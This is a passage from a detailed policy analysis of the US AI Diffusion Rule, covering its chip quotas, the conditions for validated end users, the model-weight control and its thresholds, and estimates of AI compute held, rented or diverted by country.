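New chips also increase the total from which the company calculates its percentages. If the American company had all one million of its H100-equivalents at home, it could add up to about 75,000 in Brazil, which is 7% of the new total of 1,075,000. For every 7 chips it added in Brazil after that, it would need 93 more elsewhere. A company could therefore raise its limit in Brazil by building more data centers in Texas. This served one of the rule's aims, keeping most of the computing power for AI in the United States and its partner countries.

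The percentages favored companies that were already large. A Norwegian startup with 10,000 H100-equivalents could have placed only 700 in Malaysia under universal status, less than half what it could have bought in a year under the exception for small orders. A company that planned to build mainly in Tier 2 countries could not have used universal status unless it first acquired a much larger fleet in Tier 1.

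In some cases a local company could have had more chips in its own country than an American competitor. By 2027 a national validated end user could have had 320,000 H100-equivalents there. An American company would have needed about 4.6 million worldwide for its 7% share to match that. The White House said the 7% share would likely amount to hundreds of thousands of chips, but even 200,000 would have required a fleet of almost 2.9 million. Universal status was useful mainly because a single approval covered many countries.

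Harithas cited data from the research firm SemiAnalysis showing that the United States already had more than half of the world's AI data-center capacity and that Tier 1 as a whole had more than three quarters. On average, then, the industry already met the 50% and 25% limits, but a company whose strategy was to build in the Gulf or Southeast Asia could have been far over them and had to change its plans.

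Oracle, an American cloud provider affected by the rule, complained in *America Last* (2025) that a universal validated end user would have to calculate its TPP worldwide before it could deploy any chips abroad. It also described TPP as a term made up out of thin air. The complaint about the term is weak, because BIS had used the measure in earlier chip controls and anyone can calculate it from a data sheet. The complaint about the worldwide calculation is stronger, because a large cloud company buys and retires chips all the time and would have had to keep a current count across all its subsidiaries to know whether the next shipment was allowed.

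### The conditions for validated end users

In return for access to more chips, validated end users of both kinds accepted conditions that the Bureau of Industry and Security set out in 19 numbered paragraphs. These ranged from rules on company ownership to rules on the building's windows.

Some of the physical security requirements came from US government standards. The server area could have no windows, and the site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. The company had to be able to detect tampering with the chips and have a procedure to prevent anyone from seizing them. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm every year that the data center met the cybersecurity standards.

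The company also had to vet everyone with access to the data center or its systems. BIS wanted the company to exclude people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a Tier 3 country. It could still hire someone who had worked for a private company in China, but only after extra checks on any continuing ties. During delivery, the company had to track who had custody of the chips, and it had 30 days to report a theft or loss. It also needed a procedure for disposing of old chips so that they did not reach a prohibited buyer.

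The company also could not use the chips to support military or intelligence bodies of Tier 3 countries, or activities such as censorship and unlawful surveillance. It needed permission from BIS to train a model powerful enough to fall under the weight control if the training took place, or the customer was based, outside Tier 1. It could still run such models for customers. So even a national validated end user with 320,000 H100-equivalents needed further permission to train a frontier model at home.

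The company had to report to BIS on 1 February and 1 August each year on its chips at each facility, including any it had lost, moved or sold. A separate paragraph of the regulations required another inventory report, due on 15 January and 15 July, and national users had to attach a list of their customers. Universal users had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries. Both kinds of user had to keep records for five years and allow on-site inspections by US officials. A company that broke the conditions could lose its status, in one country or worldwide.

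BIS postponed the requirements on basic data-center security, AI-specific cybersecurity and staff vetting until January 2026. A national validated end user approved in 2025 could therefore have built up as many as 100,000 H100-equivalents before these requirements applied, though it had to certify in advance that it would meet them by the deadline.

BIS said it would decide complete applications for universal status within 30 days, where appropriate, and would add no conditions beyond the published ones. It gave no such deadline for national applicants and could impose further requirements depending on the country. Harithas argued that national applicants would be at a disadvantage even under identical conditions, because large American cloud companies already had security and compliance systems that met many of the conditions. Companies in Tier 2 countries were also more likely to have cheap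 Chinese networking equipment that they would have to replace.

### What one country could receive

The allocation limited only chips that came in under ordinary licenses, though descriptions often made it sound like a limit on all chips. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, explained the quotas as the total processing power of all advanced chips that companies could export to a country in a given period. Harithas wrote that once a country had used its allocation, it could import no more chips until after 2027, although he also described the routes that did not count toward it.

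Suppose a Tier 2 country has no special agreement with Washington. Its companies use the whole allocation, and five other buyers order the maximum small quantity in each of the three years. One local company becomes a national validated end user and reaches its limit. Two American cloud companies with one million H100-equivalents each place the permitted 7% in the country. By the end of 2027 the total would be:

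| Route | H100-equivalents | Counted against the allocation? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licenses | 50,000 | Yes |
| Small orders, five buyers | 25,500 | No |
| One national validated end user | 320,000 | No |
| Two universal validated end users | 140,000 | No |
| Total | 535,500 | |

The country would have more than ten times its allocation without breaking any limit. A second national validated end user would bring the total to about 855,000. Chips that arrived before 2025 and chips below the control thresholds would add to that total.

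These are legal maximums, not predictions. The largest number in the table depends on one approval that BIS could refuse and a company with the money and electricity to run 320,000 H100s. In a country where no company gained VEU status and no American cloud company wanted to build, the total would have stayed close to 50,000 plus whatever came in through small orders. The rule therefore gave the US government wide discretion over how much computing power each country got. A forecaster who treats 50,000 as the upper limit for Malaysia, for example, is making an assumption about future approvals that is not in the rule.

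A company's change of status could also have affected the count. In an example from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a company first receives chips under a license, and these count against its host country's limit. After the company becomes a national validated end user, new chips count against its own limit instead. BIS did not explain whether the earlier chips would also be moved to the company's limit. If they were, the approval would have freed part of the country's allocation for other buyers.

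### The same cap in newer chips

A limit in TPP allows fewer chips as each chip becomes more powerful. Nvidia's B200, the successor to the H100, performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

2,250 × 16 = 36,000 TPP

790,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 21,900 chips

The allocation that would have covered almost 50,000 H100s would therefore have covered fewer than 22,000 B200s. Harithas, using slightly different figures from SemiAnalysis, calculated that it would have covered 21,987 B200s, or only 13,192 of the newer GB300s. The limit on small orders would likewise have covered 1,700 H100s but only about 750 B200s or 450 GB300s.

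The 21,900 B200s have the same TPP as the 50,000 H100s, so the calculation doesn't show a loss of computing power, although Harithas presented it as a shrinking cap. The B200s also need less space and probably less electricity. But as the leading developers add computing power, a country with a fixed allocation falls further behind them, whichever chips it buys.

A country that used its whole allocation on GB300s would have had about a third less 16-bit computing power than one that used it on H100s. Harithas's figure implies almost 60,000 TPP per GB300, which matches the chip's speed of about 15,000 trillion operations per second with 4-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, the chip has only about 40,000 TPP. BIS used the highest value, so each GB300 would have taken up almost 60,000 TPP of the allocation even if the company using it needed 16-bit arithmetic.

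Harithas also extended the calculation to 2027, using the research group Epoch AI's estimate that AI hardware performance doubles every 1.9 years. At that rate, the allocation would fall to about 6,400 of that year's best chips. He warned that future chips might improve faster or more slowly.

The limits for universal validated end users did not have this problem, because they were percentages of a company's total TPP. When an American cloud company replaced its H100s with B200s, its total TPP rose and so did the amount it could place in each Tier 2 country. The limits for national validated end users also rose until 2027, but on a schedule BIS had fixed in advance. Only the country allocation stayed the same for all three years.

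### The dashboard and the starting date

The public dashboard was a page on the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) website with a table of each country's allocation and the TPP licensed so far. BIS promised timely updates and planned to take the figures from the purchase orders in license applications. It gave 15 January 2025 as the date of the last update.

Even with full enforcement, the dashboard would have covered only part of a country's chips. In the example, it would have recorded 50,000 of the 535,500 H100-equivalents. BIS would have known about most of the rest from validated end users' reports and small-order notices, but it did not promise to publish those figures.

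The dashboard would also have recorded how many chips were authorized for shipment, not how many arrived. A company might receive a license for 10,000 H100s and then buy only 6,000. BIS said that broken or resold chips would stop counting. Validated end users had to report such losses, but the review policy for ordinary licenses contained no similar duty, so BIS would have had trouble deducting chips shipped under those licenses.

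The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also gave two starting dates for the count. In the explanatory part of the rule, BIS wrote that exports would count from the day the rule took effect, 13 January 2025. The regulation itself includes licensed chips "beginning in 2025" and excludes only those exported before 2025, which matches the 1 January 2025 date on the BIS dashboard page. The regulation normally carries more legal weight than the explanation in front of it, so 1 January is the better reading.

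The 12-day difference would hardly have mattered. The gap between the start of the count and 15 May 2025, when companies were due to begin complying with the new license requirement, was much longer. BIS said in some places that it would count exports and in others that it would add up licensed TPP, and during those months the two were not the same. A supplier that sent 5,000 H100s to Poland in March 2025 would have exported controlled chips after the count began, but it would not have needed a license, so a dashboard of licensed TPP would have left them out.

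## How model weights were controlled

The chip limits covered the machines that developers need to train advanced models. To control the finished models, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a category called 4E091 to its control list. It covered the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations (single multiplications or additions), with some exemptions. BIS removed the category in November 2026 without ever enforcing it.

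### What counted as a controlled model

BIS set the threshold at 10^26 training operations because it thought a lower one would not work. Companies already stored less powerful models in data centers around the world, and foreign developers offered similar ones. BIS expected the next generation, trained with about 10^26 operations, to make it much easier to threaten national security, for example by developing chemical weapons.

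A developer had to count the operations in the main training run and in any later training, such as fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular task. Collecting and cleaning the data did not count. BIS worked through a small example in the regulation, which gives this formula:

training operations = 6 × (number of weights) × (pieces of training data)

For each token, or word fragment, in its training data, a language model uses every weight in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight, for a total of about six. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 405 billion weights, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took 3.8 × 10^25 operations. By this formula, Meta must have used about 16 trillion tokens, and would have needed about 41 trillion to reach 10^26 operations with a model of that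 size.

### The exemptions for open models

BIS exempted every model whose weights the developer had published. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks for the time being. Small research groups could study open models for safety problems, and small companies had used them to build some of the best translation apps. BIS said it would keep monitoring the risks.

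The exemption for published weights let an American developer release a controlled model's weights to everyone, including people in China, without a license. Selling a copy of the same model to one carefully vetted bank in Brazil required a license, which BIS would presumptively refuse. Most leading developers had little reason to publish their weights, which were among their most valuable property.

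BIS also wanted to exempt closed models that were weaker than the strongest open one, because nobody would steal a model if they could download a better one. The explanatory part of the rule described this as a comparison of the models' power, but the regulation itself compared training compute. Closed models were exempt if they were trained with fewer operations than a developer would need, using the most efficient published methods, to match the most capable open model on widely used benchmarks.

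Suppose the threshold for exemption was 3 × 10^26 operations. A closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would have been exempt from the export control, even if its developer's secret methods had made it better than any open model. BIS added that the threshold should not fall as training methods improved, so that developers could keep relying on an exemption. A developer could classify its own model using official guidance, if there was any, or ask BIS to classify it.

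People who fine-tuned an open model could keep their version private and still be exempt if they stayed within a compute limit. The regulation set this limit at 2.5 × 10^25 additional operations, or 25% of the number needed to match the strongest open model, whichever was higher. (The explanatory part gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25, probably by mistake, since 2.5 × 10^25 is exactly a quarter of the main threshold.) The limit was generous, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained all of GPT-4 with about 2.1 × 10^25 operations.

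### Who could hold weights, and where

A company based in Tier 1 could receive controlled weights without a license anywhere outside Tier 3. This was more generous than the exception for chips. For example, an American cloud company could have copied a model to its data center in Saudi Arabia, but it would have needed a license or validated end user (VEU) status to send a large order of chips there.

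In return, the company had to store the weights on dedicated devices that held no other organization's data, in a facility that met the Bureau of Industry and Security's standards for data-center security, AI-specific cybersecurity and staff vetting. It also had to limit how fast data could leave through any connection to the weights. If a connection was fast enough for someone to extract the whole model within six months, the company could offer only a narrow, well-defined interface through it. Extracting a one-terabyte model in six months takes only about 63 kilobytes per second, so many ordinary connections would have fallen under this condition.

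Companies based in Tier 2 needed a license to receive controlled model weights, with a presumption of denial. A national validated end user in Saudi Arabia could therefore have owned 320,000 H100-equivalents without being allowed to keep a copy of a leading American model on them. The rule was inconsistent about a Brazilian company's office in France. Under the regulation, BIS would presume denial because the company was headquartered in Brazil, but under the explanatory part, it would presume approval because the weights were going to France.

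Under US export law, showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export, even inside the United States. BIS exempted permanent employees of Tier 1 companies from this rule. For example, an Indian engineer at a laboratory in San Francisco could have worked with weights that her employer could not have sent to an Indian company without a license.

The control also covered models trained abroad. BIS treated a data center like a factory and the weights as its product, so weights came under US law if the developer had trained them on chips subject to US controls. A French developer that trained a closed model in Sweden on Nvidia chips would have needed a US license to give the weights to a Brazilian bank. Finishing the training on uncontrolled chips would not have removed this requirement, because BIS counted a model with further training as the same controlled item. BIS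 believed nobody could reach 10^26 operations without advanced chips, and had found that many foreign developers used chips made with US technology.

### Renting chips and using models remotely

A company that owns no chips can rent a cluster, train a model on it and download the weights. BIS partly closed this route by requiring validated end users, and Tier 1 companies that bought chips under the license exception, to get its permission before renting computing power to a Tier 2 company for training a controlled model. A validated end user could fine-tune an existing controlled model without permission, using up to 25% of the operations in its original training. For a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, that allowed another 10^26, which is also the threshold for controlling a model.

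Other cloud providers had a weaker duty. BIS added a "red flag", a sign that should make an exporter ask questions, for providers that helped a company based outside Tier 1 train a controlled model. Such a provider was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for a license or tell the customer to apply. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) warned that a provider could be liable for handing the weights to the customer's American subsidiary, even before the weights had left the country.

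BIS did not restrict using models through APIs or renting chips to run them. It told validated end users it would prohibit these activities only if it put equivalent limits on computing power inside the United States.

BIS treated using a model differently from holding its weights. A developer can refuse or record an API user's requests, but someone who holds the weights can run the model without supervision, retrain it and give copies to others. The difference hardly matters for everyday work. A bank that uses a model for translation, for example, gets the same result either way. The separation works less well if a user can learn enough from the model's answers to build a similar one.

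### From chips to models

The chip caps and the weight threshold can be compared by working out how long a given number of chips would take to perform 10^26 operations. In a real training run an H100 spends much of its time waiting for data, so a common assumption is that it reaches 40% of its top speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. For the 50,000 H100s in a country allocation:

989 trillion × 0.4 × 50,000 ≈ 1.98 × 10^19 operations per second

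10^26 ÷ (1.98 × 10^19) ≈ 5.06 million seconds, or about 59 days

The last column of the table uses xAI's Grok 3, which was at the frontier soon after BIS published the rule. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 4.6 × 10^26 operations.

| H100-equivalents | Limit they correspond to | Time to reach 10^26 | Time to match Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 | One buyer's small orders in a year | 4.7 years | 22 years |
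| 50,000 | Default country allocation | 59 days | 269 days |
| 100,000 | National validated end user, end of 2025 | 29 days | 135 days |
| 320,000 | National validated end user, 2027 | 9 days | 42 days |

BIS wrote that small orders were well below what a developer would need to train the most advanced models, and the first row supports this. Even a buyer that ordered the maximum for three years, for a total of 5,100 H100s, would have needed about 19 months to reach 10^26 operations.

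BIS also claimed that the country allocation would let companies in Tier 2 develop any model "short of the frontier". The second row seems to contradict this if the frontier means 10^26 operations, the level at which BIS began to control weights. A company that obtained the whole allocation and connected the chips in a single cluster could have trained a controlled model in two months. Training with 8-bit numbers could have been even faster, because the H100 does about twice as many 8-bit operations per second and 4E091 counted all operations equally, whatever their bit length.

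The claim makes more sense if "the frontier" means the largest training runs at any given time. A country with 50,000 H100s would have needed nine months to match Grok 3, and by then the leading developers would probably have moved on. BIS expected frontier clusters in 2027 to be larger than 320,000 H100-equivalents, more than six times the allocation. Several companies would also have shared a country's chips. The allocation would therefore have made it hard for a Tier 2 country to keep up with the leading developers, but the country could still have trained a model above the threshold BIS had chosen for dangerous models.

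A validated end user needed permission to train a controlled model in Tier 2. BIS published no such condition for companies that bought chips under an ordinary license, though it could have added one to each license. Without that condition, a Brazilian company could apparently have trained a controlled model on its own chips in Brazil and used it there, as long as it did not give the weights to anyone else.

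### DeepSeek, distillation and reasoning models

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its V3 model in late December 2024. On 20 January 2025, five days after the rule appeared in the Federal Register, the company released R1, a model built on V3 that works through a problem step by step before answering. It published R1's weights and described its training in detail.

4E091 would not have covered either model. Both were open-weight, and neither is on Epoch AI's list of 33 models that probably used at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the control's threshold. Rhodium Group judged R1 comparable to OpenAI's o1, a closed model announced four months earlier, and found that DeepSeek charged about 4% as much for API access. Because anyone could download R1's weights, Nebius, a cloud company outside China, could also sell access to it, at a price only slightly higher than DeepSeek's. Rhodium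 Group took the similar price as a sign that R1 was cheap mainly because of its efficient design and not because of a subsidy.

BIS had expected foreign developers to keep offering models somewhat behind the frontier, so R1 did not contradict the agency's reasoning outright. But four months is not much time to study a new generation of models and develop protections. Rhodium Group argued that large clusters still mattered, since developers with more chips could use DeepSeek's methods to build even stronger models. DeepSeek also described its limited access to chips as a serious obstacle. These points are a good defense of the chip controls but a weaker one of the weight control, which could not stop a foreign company from giving away a strong model.

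R1 also shows a flaw in the exemption for weaker closed models. If developers could match R1 with far fewer than 10^26 operations, its release would not have raised the limit for closed models. An American company that had used 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train a closed model would still have needed a license to export it, even if R1 was better.

BIS anticipated distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. If more than 10% of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to count the operations used to generate that data toward the new model's total. If the stronger model was closed, the operations used to train it counted too. A small model trained with 10^25 operations, half of them on answers from a closed model that had taken 2 × 10^26 to train, would therefore have been controlled.

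The 10% limit still let developers use a stronger model's answers without counting any of that model's training. A developer could do nearly all of its training on ordinary text and only the last 1% on the answers. It could also publish the answers first, since BIS counted only unpublished data. A developer that uses someone else's closed model through an API usually doesn't know how many operations went into it, so it might not be able to calculate the total even if it wanted to comply.

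Reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek and OpenAI used for their reasoning models, also complicates the threshold of 10^26 operations. The model attempts many problems, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. The training operations counted toward the threshold, and the attempts probably did too under the rule on generated data. But if reinforcement learning adds more capability per operation than ordinary training, a developer can build a more dangerous model before reaching the threshold.

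The rule did not count the operations a model performs when it is used. OpenAI showed that o1 gave better answers when it ran for longer on each question, which takes more computing power. Two people with the same weights can therefore get different results, depending on how many chips they have. This makes training compute a weaker measure of what a model can do, but it also gives some support to controlling chips, because a thief who copied the weights but had few chips could not get the model's best results.

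### Training compute as a measure

The best argument for a compute threshold is that developers can apply it before they train a model. They set a compute budget at the start, so they know months in advance whether they will need a license, while nobody can test a model's abilities until it has been trained. The European Union's AI Act also uses a compute threshold, presuming that a model poses "systemic risks" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure.

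One objection is that a fixed threshold becomes outdated in two ways. Better methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, so dangerous models may fall below it. Growing budgets also push more models over it, including some that are no longer near the frontier. Epoch AI concluded that regulators who use such thresholds must either deal with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. BIS partly addressed this with the exemption tied to the strongest open model, which could raise the limit over time.

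Outsiders also have trouble checking which models exceed the threshold. In Epoch AI's latest itemized list, which ends around mid-2025, only Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative, with a likely range from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so it may be below the threshold. Eight other models on the list have no numerical estimate. The number of models above 10^26 is almost certainly higher by late 2026, since leading developers have kept increasing the size of their training runs.

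When developers don't publish enough detail, Epoch AI often estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10^25 operations. If that is too low by the same factor, the model is over the threshold. This uncertainty matters more to a forecaster who has to rely on public information than to a regulator that can demand the developer's records.

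On balance, the threshold of 10^26 training operations was a sensible way to decide which models to examine more closely. It was a weaker basis for BIS to refuse licenses by default, because training compute is a weak indicator of whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The weight control could slow the spread of advanced AI only as long as the models it covered were clearly better than those anyone could download. In autumn 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months on its index of general capability. In May 2026, it found that the gap had averaged four months since January, about as large as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

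The gap is larger for cyberattacks and cyber defense, which are closer to BIS's concerns. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had put the best open models four to seven months behind the frontier in August. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for October 2026, based on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

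BIS had set the limits for national validated end users about 12 months behind the clusters it expected at the frontier. That delay is in cluster size, so it is not directly comparable to the delay in open models' capability. Still, a company in a Tier 2 country can now download an open model close to the frontier sooner than BIS had planned to let such companies build clusters large enough to train it.

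Open models have also become more useful for paid work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that drove most of Anthropic's growth. The claim about R1 is surely too sweeping, since cloud companies were selling access to it within weeks. Still, a model can do well on benchmarks long before businesses depend on it.

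## What a count of chips by country measures and misses

A country's computing power can mean at least five different quantities:

- Licensed chips: those that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has allowed exporters to send to the country.
- Installed chips: those running in data centers in the country, whoever owns them.
- Owned chips: those belonging to the country's companies, wherever the chips are.
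- Rented chips: those that the country's companies and researchers use over a network but don't own.
- Diverted chips: those that reached the country in breach of export controls.

The country allocation in the AI Diffusion Rule limited only licensed chips. One chip can be counted in several groups, so adding the group counts together does not give a national total.

The gap between what a country hosts and what its companies own extends beyond chips. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) linked companies based in Switzerland to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but found only one position on Swiss territory. Vietnamese companies held one position, while Vietnam hosted four. They warned that neither location nor ownership proves that a government controls the activity.

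### One data center in Malaysia

Suppose BIS licenses an American cloud company to send 25,000 H100s to its data center in Malaysia. The company buys only 22,000. Of those, 2,000 disappear on the way and end up with a buyer in China. The company installs the other 20,000 and rents them all to a Chinese AI developer.

| What one counts | United States | Malaysia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed chips | 0 | 25,000 | 0 |
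| Installed chips | 0 | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Owned chips | 20,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Rented chips | 0 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Diverted chips | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |

(The table treats the Chinese buyer as the owner of the diverted chips, whatever a court might decide.)

Malaysia ranks first by licensed or installed chips, although no Malaysian company can use the data center while the Chinese developer is renting all of it. The same 20,000 chips count as American by ownership. Users in China can use 22,000 chips, but a count of chips inside China would include at most 2,000.

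If the AI Diffusion Rule had been in force, BIS would have recorded the 25,000 licensed chips and included them on its public dashboard. If the American company had been a universal validated end user, the dashboard would have left out its chips, but BIS would have received an inventory of the 20,000 installed chips twice a year. BIS could also have learned how many chips such a company owned worldwide, since the percentage limits depended on that total. It had no similar figure for companies outside the program.

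BIS would have known less about rented chips. National validated end users had to give BIS a list of their customers, but a list of names does not show how much computing power each customer uses. For the diverted chips, BIS would have depended on someone noticing and reporting the loss.

BIS did not treat renting chips as an export, so rentals fell outside the ordinary licensing system. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this position to a 2009 advisory opinion. Under the November 2026 rule, an exporter needs a license if it knows that a data center will provide a Chinese company with more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 760 H100s.

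The Wall Street Journal reported a similar case in 2025, in which Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March with hard drives of training data, according to Fortune (2025). They planned to build models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centers and bring the models back to China. Malaysia's government said it was verifying the reports. If they are accurate, China gained the use of these chips without importing any, so no trade statistic would show it.

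### Where the chips are

Few official figures exist for AI computing power by country. Federal Reserve staff (2026) compared countries using Epoch AI's data on large clusters. They described the Chinese figures as lower bounds because the data covered only verified systems and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure.

Customs records are the closest thing to an official count. In October 2026, Epoch AI introduced an import database that combines them with figures for domestic production. The method works because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the data. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China made itself. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026.

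China has about 18% of the chips but 10% of the computing power, which implies that its average chip is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. A forecaster who counts chips without adjusting for performance would therefore overstate China's position considerably.

In principle this method covers the world's whole supply, so the main risk is counting chips in the wrong country. Tom's Hardware pointed out that AI servers cannot be told apart from cheap laptops by trade codes alone. Chips may also be passing through a country on their way to another. Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of graphics processors between January and April 2025, 32% more than in all of 2024, according to Notebookcheck. At $25,000 per chip, roughly the price Harithas assumed, that would buy about 258,000 H100s, or five times the default country allocation. Analysts could not tell whether Malaysian data centers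 were using these processors or companies were re-exporting them. Nvidia's accounts did not help, because the company reports sales by the customer's billing location.

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) counted clusters directly in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, compiling a list of about 500 systems from company announcements, web searches and existing lists. They looked up each system's location, owner, and number and type of chips. The United States had about 75% of the total performance as of March 2025, and China had 15%.

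Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. If it covers 15%, the clusters they found in the United States make up only about 11% of world capacity. They infer the rest of the American share by assuming that the clusters they missed are distributed similarly across countries. They think this is broadly true, and the customs data support them for the United States, since that method has quite different gaps but gives almost the same share. The two methods agree less well on China.

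The cluster data are much weaker for small countries, because the dataset includes a system only if it had at least 1% of the leading system's performance when it started operating. The leader in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, so a new cluster needed about 2,000 H100s to qualify. A Brazilian university that bought 1,700 H100s, the most the AI Diffusion Rule allowed in a year as a small order, would not have been in the dataset.

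Epoch AI also tracks individual large data centers. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that Epoch's list had more than 60 sites in July 2026, with three of the top 60 in China. The sites represent about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the computing power deployed worldwide, which implies a world total of about 44 million. The list therefore omits almost three quarters of that total, and possibly more, because it includes sites still under construction.

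Any such count also goes out of date quickly. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the world's capacity has grown about 3.3-fold per year since 2022. If a country kept all its chips but added none for a year, its share would fall by about 70%.

### Who owns them and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates ownership by starting from chipmakers' sales and assigning the chips to buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. It found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. American companies' total share must be higher, since others, including xAI and the cloud company CoreWeave, also own chips.

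Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which presents these data, doesn't give the chips' locations. A chip that Microsoft owns in Malaysia counts as Microsoft's, just like one in Texas. Rented chips count toward the cloud company, not the user, so OpenAI and Anthropic own very few by this measure, although they are among the world's largest users. A significant minority of the stock is listed under "Other" and could belong to companies in many countries.

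The margin of error is large compared with the limits in the AI Diffusion Rule. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected a mistake that had inflated the world total by around 1 million H100-equivalents (*Changelog*, 2026). That was about 5% of the total, but 20 times the default country allocation. Two weeks later it added its estimate of diverted chips, which raised the Chinese total even though China had not bought any new chips.

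Epoch AI also uses a different unit from the regulations. It compares chips by their speed with 8-bit numbers, which makes a GB300 worth about 2.5 H100s. The regulations use TPP, which reflects the GB300's faster 4-bit speed and makes it worth about 3.8. A country that bought only GB300s would therefore appear to have about 50% more computing power when measured in TPP.

Cloud services offer another way to compare countries. In *人工智能计算主权* (AI compute sovereignty), researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities asked how much AI computing power is on each country's territory, what nationality the data centers' owners are, and what nationality the chip vendors are. The last question adds a form of dependence that the Malaysian example leaves out. Even if a Malaysian company owned and used the data center, it would still rely on an American company for new chips.

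The study covers nine cloud providers with about 70% of the global market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the researchers counted 225 cloud regions, which are groups of large, connected data centers. They found AI chips in 132 regions across 33 countries, 24 of which had infrastructure for training models. The study leaves out the rest of the cloud market and all private clusters, and it counts a region with 1,000 chips the same as one with 100,000. It is good evidence that most countries have no AI cloud region run by a major provider, but it can't show what share of the world's AI chips any country has.

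Rented chips are the hardest to assign to a country. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 were available for anyone to rent. This is a very loose upper bound on Chinese use, because customers worldwide compete for the same chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses rented chips unless cloud companies must identify their customers.

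Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers detected signs of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Chinese models. The developers could have rented the chips abroad or used diverted ones at home, so the finding does not show which country's total should include them.

### Estimates of diverted chips

Early estimates of chip smuggling to China were very low. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, guessed that the number for 2023 would be in the hundreds, or plausibly the low thousands, but admitted that it had little information (CNAS, 2023). Its next estimate, announced in *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S* (CNAS, 2025), was 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024, with a median of 140,000.

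Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, who made the 2024 estimate, used press reports and chips offered for sale inside China. They found 132 listings for controlled chips on three online marketplaces. Server listings averaged about 1,200 chips in stock, and listings for individual cards averaged about 400. Together the listings implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS (2025) called the data patchy and likely unreliable. Listings can overstate the number of chips when sellers exaggerate their stock or advertise the same chips as another seller, and they miss chips sold in private deals.

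Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) has the most detailed newer estimate, a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents diverted to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI reached this figure by estimating how many chips had left legitimate supply chains and, separately, how many dealers were selling inside China.

Epoch AI based its supply-chain estimate on allegations from indictments and investigative journalism. These add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for almost 90% of that. In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported more chips than were in its data centers. Neither case provides a confirmed count of chips that reached China, so Epoch AI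 adjusted for allegations that might be false or exaggerated.

It then had to guess what share of all diversion investigators had found. It used a median of 25%, with a likely range of 10 to 80%, based partly on research about tax evasion and corporate fraud. This guess affects the result more than anything else in the calculation. If known cases put 150,000 H100-equivalents in China, the true total is 600,000 at a detection rate of 25%, 1.5 million at 10%, and less than 190,000 at 80%. The supply-chain estimate was about 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

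The dealer-based estimate multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells in a year. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. After allowing for chips that don't go through dealers, it estimated about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Averaging the two estimates narrowed the range, which is reasonable if their errors are independent. But both rely on what journalists uncovered, so they could be wrong in the same direction.

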